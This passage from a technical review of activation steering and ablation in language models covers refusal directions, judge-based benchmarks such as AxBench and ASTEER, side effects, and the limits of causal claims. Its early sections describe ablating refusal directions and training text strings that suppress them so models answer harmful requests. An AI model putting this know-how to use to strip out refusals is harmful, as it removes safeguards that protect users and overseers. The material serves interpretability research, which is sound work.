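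These results are strong evidence that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal on the prompts tested, but weaker evidence about what it means. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the tokens after it. Prompts that stop a model from refusing can leave its representation of harmfulness in place.

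### Several directions and several kinds of refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues also challenged the claim that there is only one refusal direction. They searched for sets of directions at right angles to each other where any mixture with positive weights would control refusal, and found sets of up to five directions in all the models they tested. As the number of directions grew, more of the mixtures worked badly.

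Two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent. Ablating one leaves the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute from the altered activation, so the other may be weaker there. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this whichever of the two they removed. They then searched for directions that could be removed without weakening the others at any layer, and still found several whose removal reduced refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together increased the rate of harmful answers. It took four to exceed the rate from removing the difference-of-means direction.

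The effects of these directions seem to add up, so that removing one is enough to change whether the model refuses some prompts. If the directions were backups for one another, removing one should have had little effect. However, the search looked for directions that change refusal, so it could have found ones that the model rarely uses. As a partial check, the researchers trained strings of text to suppress one of the directions, and adding these to harmful requests produced harmful answers 36% of the time. This suggests that text can change the model's activations along that direction, but it doesn't show that ordinary requests do.

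Whether a direction is necessary for refusal also depends on why the model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built one vector for each of 11 categories of refusal, including harmful requests, requests for things a model can't do, and questions with missing information. Most pairs of vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them made the model refuse harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates, so the vectors would have seemed interchangeable from a steering test alone.

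Ablating the vector built from harmful requests nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests. The reduction in these categories may have been very small. Joad and colleagues balanced their main test set so that the unaltered model refused exactly half of the prompts it should refuse, and if the same holds for these categories, 50% means no change. They conclude that several components produce refusal. However, ablating one vector built from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly, so the categories may also share a direction that the safety prompts capture only in part.

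### Removing a direction at the last layer

Ablation can be erratic even when the vector comes from a standard recipe. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, studied the last layer, where its effect has an exact formula. After this layer, only the final normalisation and the output matrix W remain. With the fixed weights of the normalisation folded into W, and d entries in the activation, ablating u to zero gives

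new logits = k × [old logits − √d × cos(h, u) × Wu]

The factor k is positive, so it doesn't change which token ranks highest. The list Wu is the same for every prompt, so the ablation always raises and lowers the same tokens, by an amount that depends on the cosine between the activation and u.

In Llama-3.2-3B, this cosine averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones. The ablation therefore shifted activations on harmless prompts almost as much as on harmful ones, but in the opposite direction. After the ablation, 86% of answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal, and 44% of answers to harmless prompts changed substantially.

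Dang and Ngo attribute this to a large component that last-layer activations share, like the 18 units in the earlier table. Their correction, Centered Ablation, removes the part of u that points along the average harmless activation, then ablates the remaining direction. This shifted the average cosines to 0.58 and 0.00 but hardly changed the gap between them. The rate of fluent harmful answers rose from 10% to 57%, and the share of harmless answers that changed fell to 26%.

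In Gemma-2-9B, the uncorrected ablation changed the logits so much that it overrode the model's original token rankings. The model produced the same few tokens at every step, and half of the outputs collapsed into repetition, compared with 1% with the correction.

Dang and Ngo propose three diagnostics that a researcher can calculate from stored activations before the model writes anything:

- The overlap is the size of the cosine between u and the average harmless activation. Across eight models, it predicted how many harmless answers the correction would preserve, with a rank correlation of 0.98.
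- The efficacy is the share of harmful prompts on which ablation changes the most probable next token. The correction raised the rate of harmful answers by 29 and 46 points in the two models with an efficacy below 0.6, and changed it by less than 3 points in the other six.
- The collapse index is the spread of the changes in the logits divided by the spread of the logits themselves. It exceeded 1 only in Gemma-2-9B with the uncorrected vector, the one case of widespread collapse.

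They recorded predictions for five of the models before generating any text, and four of the predictions were right. The cut-offs are still uncertain because one depends on two models and the other on a single model.

They also tried replacing the component with its harmless mean. This produced harmful answers about as often as the correction did, or more often, but on the three models with the largest overlap, the share of harmless answers it changed was 39 to 46 points higher. In the earlier table, mean replacement left harmless prompts untouched because they all had the same value. The values for real prompts vary around their mean, and mean replacement also removes that variation.

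Ablation at the last layer can suppress certain words but can't alter the steps that led to them, so a failure there is little evidence about earlier layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the corrected ablation removed the usual opening of a refusal, but 116 of 240 answers then avoided the request with different wording. When Dang and Ngo removed emotions at three times the normal strength, emotional vocabulary fell by 60%, while the emotion a judge found in the text fell by only 19 points.

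### Matching the size of the change

A targeted ablation may do more damage than a random one just because it removes more, which was a weakness of the control in *Nine Emotion Centroids*. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*. They used texts labelled with eight emotions to build a seven-dimensional subspace in two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 3 billion parameters), and removed it while the models classified texts as positive or negative.

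On 600 tweets, fully removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy by 9.33 points in the smaller model and 9.67 in the larger one, while removing a random seven-dimensional subspace lowered it by 0.78 and 0.46 points. But removing the emotion subspace also changed far more of the activations' squared length, 4.66% in the smaller model and 8.10% in the larger one, compared with 0.77% and 0.35% for the random subspaces.

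Khan and colleagues therefore removed only a fraction β of the emotion component, chosen for each text to match the squared size of the random change:

h′ = h − βQQᵀh

The squared change is proportional to β², so the averages give a β of about √(0.77/4.66) = 0.41 in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger one. When the changes were matched in size, removing the emotion subspace reduced performance by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random ones. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger model's result on tweets was significant under one correction method but not the other.

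The matched test shows that changes to the emotion subspace affect tweet classification more than changes of the same size to a random subspace. It leaves roughly 60% to 80% of the emotion component in place, so it doesn't test whether the models need the subspace. Enlarging the random removal until it matched the full emotion removal would be a useful second control.

The effect may also have little to do with emotion specifically, because the emotion subspace contained between 41% and 67% of the squared length of a separately estimated sentiment direction. Removing other subspaces that contain as much of the sentiment direction would show whether removing emotion has any additional effect.

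### When ablation changes little

Ablating a direction may leave the behaviour unchanged even if the model uses that direction, because of a floor or ceiling effect or because the model holds the same information elsewhere. Other components may also compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was removed during factual recall, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to compensate.

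One cause of self-repair is the normalisation before the output. Suppose an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, adds 1 to the logit of the correct answer, and everything else adds 15. Removing the head can make the activation slightly shorter, and the normalisation then scales up what remains. If the increase is 2%, the remaining 15 becomes 15.3, so the logit falls by 0.7 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimated that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though the amount varied greatly.

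Ahmad and colleagues offer another explanation: some components oppose the signal all along, and stop when it disappears. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons (single units of an MLP) carried more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers changed this signal in steps and measured how much each later component contributed to the answer. A component that only switched on after a loss would stay flat at first and then rise. Instead, contributions changed roughly in a straight line:

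contribution = baseline + γ × dose

Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the dose. Of these, 52 had a negative γ, so they counteracted the signal in the unaltered model. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well.

Suppose a neuron adds 4 logits to the correct answer and a later component subtracts 1 in response. Removing the neuron's signal lowers the total from 3 to 0. This loss of 3 is the neuron's overall effect on the behaviour, but it is smaller than the 4 logits the neuron adds directly, even though nothing in the model has reacted to the removal.

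Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. This could be consistent with the estimate of 30%, because they mostly swapped a signal for its opposite, which may not shorten the activation the way deletion does. Their evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and they selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so opposition may be less common elsewhere.

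A researcher can narrow down the cause of a null result by removing several candidate directions together and checking whether a probe can still recover the information. If removing them together has an effect that removing each one alone did not, the information was probably duplicated across directions.

### When ablation changes a great deal

A large effect is also ambiguous, because the new value may put the model in a state it never normally enters. Later layers may then stop working properly, which could make the behaviour disappear even if those layers don't normally use the direction. A value taken from another prompt does occur naturally, but its combination with the rest of the activation may not.

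Dang and Ngo ran two standard classifiers on the same outputs from a collapsed Gemma-2-9B. One labeled 1.7% of them harmful and the other 98.3%, so the model looked almost entirely safe or almost entirely compliant depending on the classifier. The two classifiers largely agreed on fluent outputs.

Standard ability tests may miss the side effects of ablation. The ablations that Dang and Ngo tested changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by at most 0.7 points, yet one of them substantially changed 88% of a model's answers to harmless requests. Many of the new answers were just as good, but the ablation clearly affected more than refusal. Arditi and colleagues' measurements of loss on ordinary text are therefore better evidence of limited side effects than their multiple-choice scores.

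### Repeating an ablation under different instructions

None of these studies repeats an ablation across paraphrases of the same request. Arditi and colleagues came closest by testing each ablated model with 12 different system settings, including no system prompt. The rate of harmful answers averaged 30.0% in Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% in Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2's rate was 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains detailed safety instructions, and 79.9% without a system prompt.

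The safety instructions can't be the whole explanation, because giving the same default prompt to Qwen 7B lowered its rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. In Llama-2, a system prompt may move requests further from the boundary or cause refusals through other directions. The prompt formats Arditi and colleagues list for their models contain no system prompt, so the vector may not capture what a system prompt adds. Either way, the direction was necessary for most of Llama-2 7B's refusals in one setting and for far fewer in another.

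Khan and colleagues compared four wordings of their sentiment instruction, but only in the unaltered models. Across these wordings, the larger model's accuracy on film reviews ranged from 79.18% to 87.80%. They ran the ablations with only the first wording, and the matched removal of emotion lowered the score by 0.57 points more than random removal did. They scored the two tests differently, but a change of wording could plausibly hide or reverse an effect that small.

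## Large tests on free-form answers, across many concepts and models

Most of the experiments above compared the logits of fixed answers or searched for stock phrases, so they couldn't show whether steering degrades a longer answer. Since 2025, several groups have tested steering on free-form answers across dozens or hundreds of concepts. These tests cover many more behaviours than the multiple-choice studies, but not always a wider range of prompts.

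### How a judge model scores an answer

Nobody can read a million answers, so researchers have a second language model, the judge, rate them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, introduced a scoring scheme that much later work has adopted. The judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

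score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any of the ratings is 0.

| Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The harmonic mean gives 0 both to a good answer without the concept and to a fluent answer that has the concept but ignores the question. An ordinary average would give each of them 1.33. Each answer's harmonic mean can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.9 across answers could mean that 45% scored 2 or that 60% scored 1.5, with the rest scoring 0 in either case. The third and fourth rows show that a method can gain as much from a stronger concept as it loses from a less relevant answer.

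Other studies keep the ratings separate or replace them with classes. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports separate scores from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5-nano to classify each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently).

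Fan and colleagues also checked their judge against three people, using 600 randomly chosen answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The judge's κ with the human labels was also 0.83, and its κ with a stronger model, GPT-5.5, was 0.74. These are good values, but they cover all three classes together, so the judge could be less reliable on the difficult cases between under-steering and success.

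A judge may also favor a method that relies on the same model. *AXBENCH* used GPT-4o-mini to write the training answers that contain each concept, and *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) names the same model as the benchmark's judge. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also used GPT-4o-mini to write the instructions when it reproduced the prompting baseline, which scored 1.079 against the original 1.075. Many of the concept labels are vague, and GPT-4o-mini probably interprets a label the same way when it writes a prompt as when it judges the answer. This would give prompting an advantage over directions taken from the steered model's activations.

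### AxBench: 500 concepts compared with prompting

AxBench takes its 500 concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction had an automatically generated text label. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary user requests. They generated answers at 14 steering strengths, used five instructions to choose the best strength and scored the method on the other five. Using separate instructions for scoring avoids the bias of reporting the best of many results on the same prompts, although the strength is still tuned for every concept.

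They tested two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. They also measured how well each method could detect the concept in text, using AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing). These are averages over the four settings:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
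| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. The difference of means detected concepts as well as any other method but steered poorly, and the probe's direction steered even worse. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor at making the model write about it. Researchers who want to name a direction after a concept need to test both detection and steering.

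The training examples may explain some of the gap. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept, while the model being steered wrote the ones without it, so the difference of means also includes a difference in authorship. The topics differ as well. Positive examples for a concept from programming all answer programming requests, but only 15% of the shared negative examples do. If c is the effect of the concept itself, the difference of means is roughly

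v = c + 0.85 × (average for code − average for other requests)

Adding v would then push the model towards code in general. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that this way of sampling instructions introduces a confound, and corrects it in new training data for other models.

The test prompts are also demanding because, as *Improved Representation Steering* points out, the concept usually has nothing to do with the instruction. In one training example, the instruction asks for a list of minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling and casinos. The unsteered model is very unlikely to mention casinos, so most prompts probably start far from the behavioural boundary, and an answer that does mention them risks losing relevance. Bhalla and colleagues instead wrote prompts that left room for almost any topic. The two designs measure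 different things, so a method could do well on one and badly on the other.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the concepts for being too fine-grained and the prompts for being sampled at random instead of designed for each concept. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the labels favour individual words over abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor results of sparse autoencoders.

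### Methods that claim to match prompting

Later work has improved on both weak and strong methods from AxBench. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects directions from a sparse autoencoder by their effect on the model's output, because most directions that respond to a concept in the input don't promote it in the output. This nearly tripled the steering score in Gemma-2-9B and made sparse autoencoders the best activation method at one of the two layers. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

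Two methods have scored higher than prompting itself. HyperSteer trains a separate network to produce a steering vector from a written description. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, developed A-PSR, which adds a vector at every layer with a strength that depends on the activation at each token. They train it to reproduce the changes that an instruction in the prompt causes. They report these scores for layer 20, although A-PSR itself intervenes at all layers:

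| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A-PSR beat prompting only because its answers expressed the concept more strongly. In the smaller model, relevance fell noticeably, but the harmonic mean lets a stronger concept offset this.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested whether such gains hold when the evaluation counts more side effects. Their benchmark, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on the same two models. Its measures of damage include fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more damage on average. A-PSR raised the concept rating in the larger model by 1.30 points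 out of 2 but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. This average gives 11 measures equal weight, though a user may care much more about some of these losses than others.

A comparison can also hold coherence fixed. On a set of questions about personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting, then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference of means scored 74.8 out of 100 at a coherence of 80, but only 34.8 when its coherence matched that of prompting. Prompting scored 71.6 and A-PSR 83.9. The score of 74.8 alone would have made the difference of means look slightly better than prompting.

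Throwing out poor answers and averaging the rest is less safe. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tried excluding AxBench concepts for which fluency or relevance fell below a minimum. Different methods fell short on different concepts, so the comparison had to use only concepts for which every method met the minimum. Raising the minimum from 1.4 to 1.5 increased one method's apparent gain from 96% to 119%, because the stricter rule removed concepts that this method had handled badly.

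Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the rules for choosing a strength also differ. Wu and colleagues choose a strength for each concept, using five prompts. Yang and colleagues choose one for each method, using the same prompts on which they report its effects. *On Potentiality and Actuality* instead tunes the learning rate for each concept, using results on the other 499 concepts. This is closest to the situation of someone who has a new concept and no time to tune.

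### ASTEER: 1.42 million answers

Fan and colleagues kept the results at every strength, which shows how narrow the range of successful strengths can be. Their dataset, ASTEER, has 150 concepts and 50 prompts. The concepts form three groups of 50:

- low-level concepts, about form ("response with emojis", "response in exactly 2 sentences")
- mid-level concepts, about style and structure (a formal tone, a clarifying question)
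- high-level concepts, about persona, topic and framing (a research scientist, a mention of music)

They built each vector from 50 answers with the concept and 50 without it, either as a difference of means or as the direction found by a probe. They tried 45 strengths for the difference-of-means vectors and 18 for the probe vectors, in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. This gives 150 × 50 × 63 × 3, or about 1.42 million answers.

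As the strength increased, under-steering steadily became less common and over-steering more common, and the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked was narrow for some concepts and wide for others. The right strength also depended on the method and model. In two of the models, probe vectors needed strengths about 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did.

These are the percentages of answers that the judge labelled successful:

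| Model | Vector | All concepts | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

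The overall success rates of 10.7% to 23.2% are averages over all the strengths tried, including those that were far too weak or too strong. If each prompt had nine strengths that worked out of the 45 tried, the rate would be 20%, even though someone who chose the right strength for each prompt would succeed every time. The rates therefore measure the share of tested strengths that worked, not how often steering works at the best strength.

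Counting a prompt as steerable if any strength succeeds has the opposite problem. Suppose the judge has an independent 2% chance of labeling each failed answer as successful. If all 45 attempts fail, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%. Testing the chosen strength again on a new answer would help remove these errors.

Before calculating the rates, Fan and colleagues excluded every prompt-concept pair for which the unsteered answer already counted as a success, such as an academic tone in the summary of an academic paper. The rates therefore don't attribute behaviour that was already there to steering. But the results also can't show whether a vector sometimes removes a concept that the model would otherwise have expressed.

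The exclusion may also help explain why low-level concepts did worst. In all six rows, the overall rate is slightly below the plain average of the three groups, although each group started with 50 concepts. That would happen if the exclusion removed more mid- and high-level pairs than low-level ones. Unsteered answers would then show mid- and high-level concepts more often, and the remaining pairs for these concepts might also start closer to the boundary. Fan and colleagues suggest instead that linear vectors capture surface features less well. Several low-level concepts also require the model to count, as in "exactly 5 bullet points", and it's hard to see how adding the same vector at every token would make a model stop at the right number.

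Heyman and Vandeputte provide better evidence that formatting is hard to steer, because a script rather than a judge checked the answers. Across 12 kinds of formatting instruction, Gemma-2-9B's answers satisfied 11.4% of the instructions when the model was neither steered nor given them. Adding a trained vector at constant strength to one layer raised this only to 13.4%. The best version of A-PSR reached 71.9%, and putting the instruction in the prompt reached 85.7%.

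### Predicting success from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues used ASTEER to train SteerBoost, a classifier that predicts the outcome before the model has written a full answer. They let the steered model write a few tokens, then ran the same tokens through the unsteered model. Because the text is identical, any difference in activations comes from steering. The classifier uses measures such as the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector, computed at up to six tokens and several later layers.

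The classifier's score is macro-F1, which weights the three classes equally. For each class, it combines the share of members the classifier finds with the share of its predictions that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1. On new pairings of prompts with concepts seen in training, the classifier scored about 0.80 with difference-of-means vectors. On 30 new concepts, it scored about 0.7, and slightly lower with probe vectors. Using only properties of the steering vector, mainly its length and strength, gave 0.50 to 0.64 on new concepts, so the activations add useful information.

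With the difference of means, the first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the information the classifier used. The classifier recognised over-steering most reliably, finding 87% to 93% of cases, but it mistook 20% to 37% of successes for under-steering. It is therefore better at detecting that an intervention has broken the answer than at determining whether a weak effect is enough. When used to rank strengths for a new prompt, it found a successful one about 98% as often as a full search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

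### Fifty behaviours, from personality to public figures

Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it, each combined with 20 questions, and added it at layer 15. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
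|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen general tendencies but can't supply the specific knowledge that an impersonation needs. The prompting score shows that the model has this knowledge, so steering is failing to bring it out. That could be a limit of steering in general or of a single vector at one middle layer. They acknowledge that other layers might work better.

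The trait scores don't measure how much steering degrades the answer. Across all behaviours, average relevance was 44.0 with steering and 78.6 or more with prompting, while average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A score of 90.8 for personality therefore doesn't show that steered answers were as useful as prompted ones. The ranking of categories is also uncertain, because Bas and Novak report that in a separate test of different steering strengths, archetypes and style cues peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower.

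Bas and Novak found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio did predict steerability in multiple-choice tests, but it corrects for the spread within each class, which Bas and Novak's raw difference does not. Applying the same predictor to both kinds of test would show whether the results differ because of the free-form answers or because of the correction for spread.

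### More models and more side effects

These tests use a few small models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examines how well steering methods carry over to other models, using up to 36 models from 14 families with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Its tasks were multiple-choice questions and word pairs, so its results are better evidence about how models differ than about free-form answers.

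One of the methods, DoLa, compares the model's final prediction with the prediction read from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability has grown. It does not change the activations. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA, choosing the best settings for each. Accuracy on questions with a single correct option rose in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. They also found that the original calculation had exaggerated Llama 7B's improvement on another measure, where the score had appeared to rise from 0.41 to 0.64. The corrected figure was 0.52.

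They also tested function vectors and the related task vectors, which replace an activation instead of adding to it. Results varied widely between models, and many models showed no improvement even after an extensive search over settings. Tan and colleagues had found that datasets that are hard to steer in one model tend to be hard to steer in others. The newer results show that a method developed on one model family may still fail on another.

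Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, examined what else changes when steering succeeds. They used five methods, some of which add a direction and some of which ablate one, to make three models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then measured the effects on 17 datasets, which also cover reasoning, honesty, moral judgement, political views and social behaviour such as flattery. Their measure of unintended change, which they call entanglement, is

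entanglement = √[average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over the datasets not targeted]

Squaring counts improvements and losses equally. It also gives a 40-point change on one of 16 datasets the same result, 10, as a 10-point change on all of them, so the individual scores matter too.

Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most, while reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so a test of reasoning alone would have missed most of the changes. Making models answer harmful requests also made them more sycophantic. Reducing one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

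Such side effects are evidence against the claim that a direction represents only the behaviour it was built for. They don't show that the model links hallucination with politics, because the opposite shifts in two models could also come from whatever else each vector contained. As in Goyal and Daumé's study of over-refusal, the intervention changed other behaviour as well as the target. Yang and colleagues found a sign that some side effects depend on the direction. Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline, which a general disturbance wouldn't explain.

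### How varied the prompts are

The number of answers in these tests can give a misleading idea of how many situations they cover.

| Study | Test prompts | Control of wording | Control of starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Ten per concept, half of them for tuning | None | None |
| Fan and colleagues | 50, the same for every concept | None | Excludes pairs that already show the concept |
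| Bas and Novak | 1,000 per behaviour | None | None |
| Siu and colleagues | 17 datasets with different tasks | None | Subtracts the unsteered score |
| Yang and colleagues | AlpacaEval and several ability and safety tests | Four other languages | Subtracts the unsteered score |

ASTEER has 1.42 million answers but only 50 prompts, and two of those are requests for instructions on making chocolate chip cookies. If the success rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 50 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points (15/√50). Adding more concepts or steering strengths can't reduce this error. AxBench draws separate instructions for each concept, so it covers more prompts in total, but five test prompts per concept are too few to conclude much about any one concept.

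Fan and colleagues found that results varied less between prompts than between concepts. This is encouraging, but the prompts all came from one collection of instructions and were much less varied than the concepts. Each prompt's success rate is also an average over 150 concepts, so it can hide cases where particular vectors work badly on particular prompts, as happened in the multiple-choice studies.

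Each test in AxBench and ASTEER consists of one request and one answer, and AxBench stops each answer after 128 tokens. These tests can't show whether a steered behaviour lasts through a long conversation or continues after a user objects.

The change of language in SteerScope comes closest to testing the same requests in different words. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength in English, then kept it fixed for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are the changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B in each rating, averaged over 50 concepts:

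| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

With the difference of means, the concept gain was the same in the other languages, but the loss of relevance more than doubled. The loss of fluency also rose, from 0.26 to 0.58. Measuring only the concept would have made the vector look equally effective in all five languages. The judge may be less accurate outside English, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because relevance fell much less with prompting.

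Subtracting the unsteered score corrects only for differences in the average starting point, and none of these studies groups prompts by margin. Such grouping is harder with free text, because there is no fixed pair of answers with logits to compare. A researcher could instead sample many unsteered answers to each prompt and record how often the concept appears, though sampling is a poor guide when the concept almost never appears.

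## Does a successful intervention show how the model normally works?

A steering vector can change a model's behaviour on every benchmark through a process that the model never uses on its own. This matters little for controlling the model, but it limits what an experiment can show about how the model normally works. Several studies from 2026 examine this problem, some with theory and some by comparing steered activations with ordinary ones.

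### Which claims an experiment can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before. For refusal, the levels are:

- Association: do certain activations go together with refusal? A probe can answer this.
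- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Steering and ablation can answer this, as an average over the prompts tested.
- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, would the model have refused if the activation had been different?

An association between an activation and refusal is weaker causal evidence than an intervention, because an earlier layer might detect harm and affect both. The activation would then predict refusal without causing it. Setting the activation directly removes the earlier layer's influence on its value.

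An average effect doesn't show how steering affects individual prompts, because steering can increase the target behavior on average while decreasing it on many prompts.

A researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention, and Tan and colleagues measured the effect of their steering vectors on each prompt this way. It is harder to determine how the model would have behaved if it had represented a concept differently. For example, to test whether the model would still have refused a request if it had represented that request as harmless, a researcher has to know which change to the activations alters that representation and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about such counterfactuals largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, meaning data in which the relevant property varies in a known way.

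Even at the right level, the evidence may fit several explanations equally well, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. A steering experiment shows that the output varies with λ when the activation is h + λv, so v can be used to control the model. Other vectors may work equally well, and v may combine several concepts. Testing on more kinds of prompt doesn't always narrow down the explanations. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, altered vectors remained indistinguishable from the originals across diverse prompts.

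Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They found that about half the claims were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. This was a pilot study, and the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

### Activations that no prompt produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions can move activations outside the model's normal range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is dormant in normal use.

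For example, suppose a later layer computes x + max(0, y − 10) from two coordinates of the activation, and y never exceeds 5 on real text. Steering y from 3 to 8 takes it outside its normal range but has no effect. Steering it from 3 to 15 adds 5 to the result, through a term that is always 0 on real text. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that y normally controls the behaviour.

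There is no general method for telling whether a successful intervention works through the mechanism the model normally uses or through a different one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out one reason: researchers don't know which interventions on a real network work through its normal mechanism, so they have no known cases on which to test a method.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can produce. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space, and the function from prompts to activations doesn't reach the steered ones. The proof assumes that

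- the network is built from functions that equal their Taylor series near every point (real-analytic functions), such as the common GELU
- training started from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and took a finite number of steps
- activations are exact real numbers, without rounding

Take a prompt s to be steered and any other prompt s′. The squared distance between the steered activation on s and the ordinary activation on s′ is a function of the model's weights Θ:

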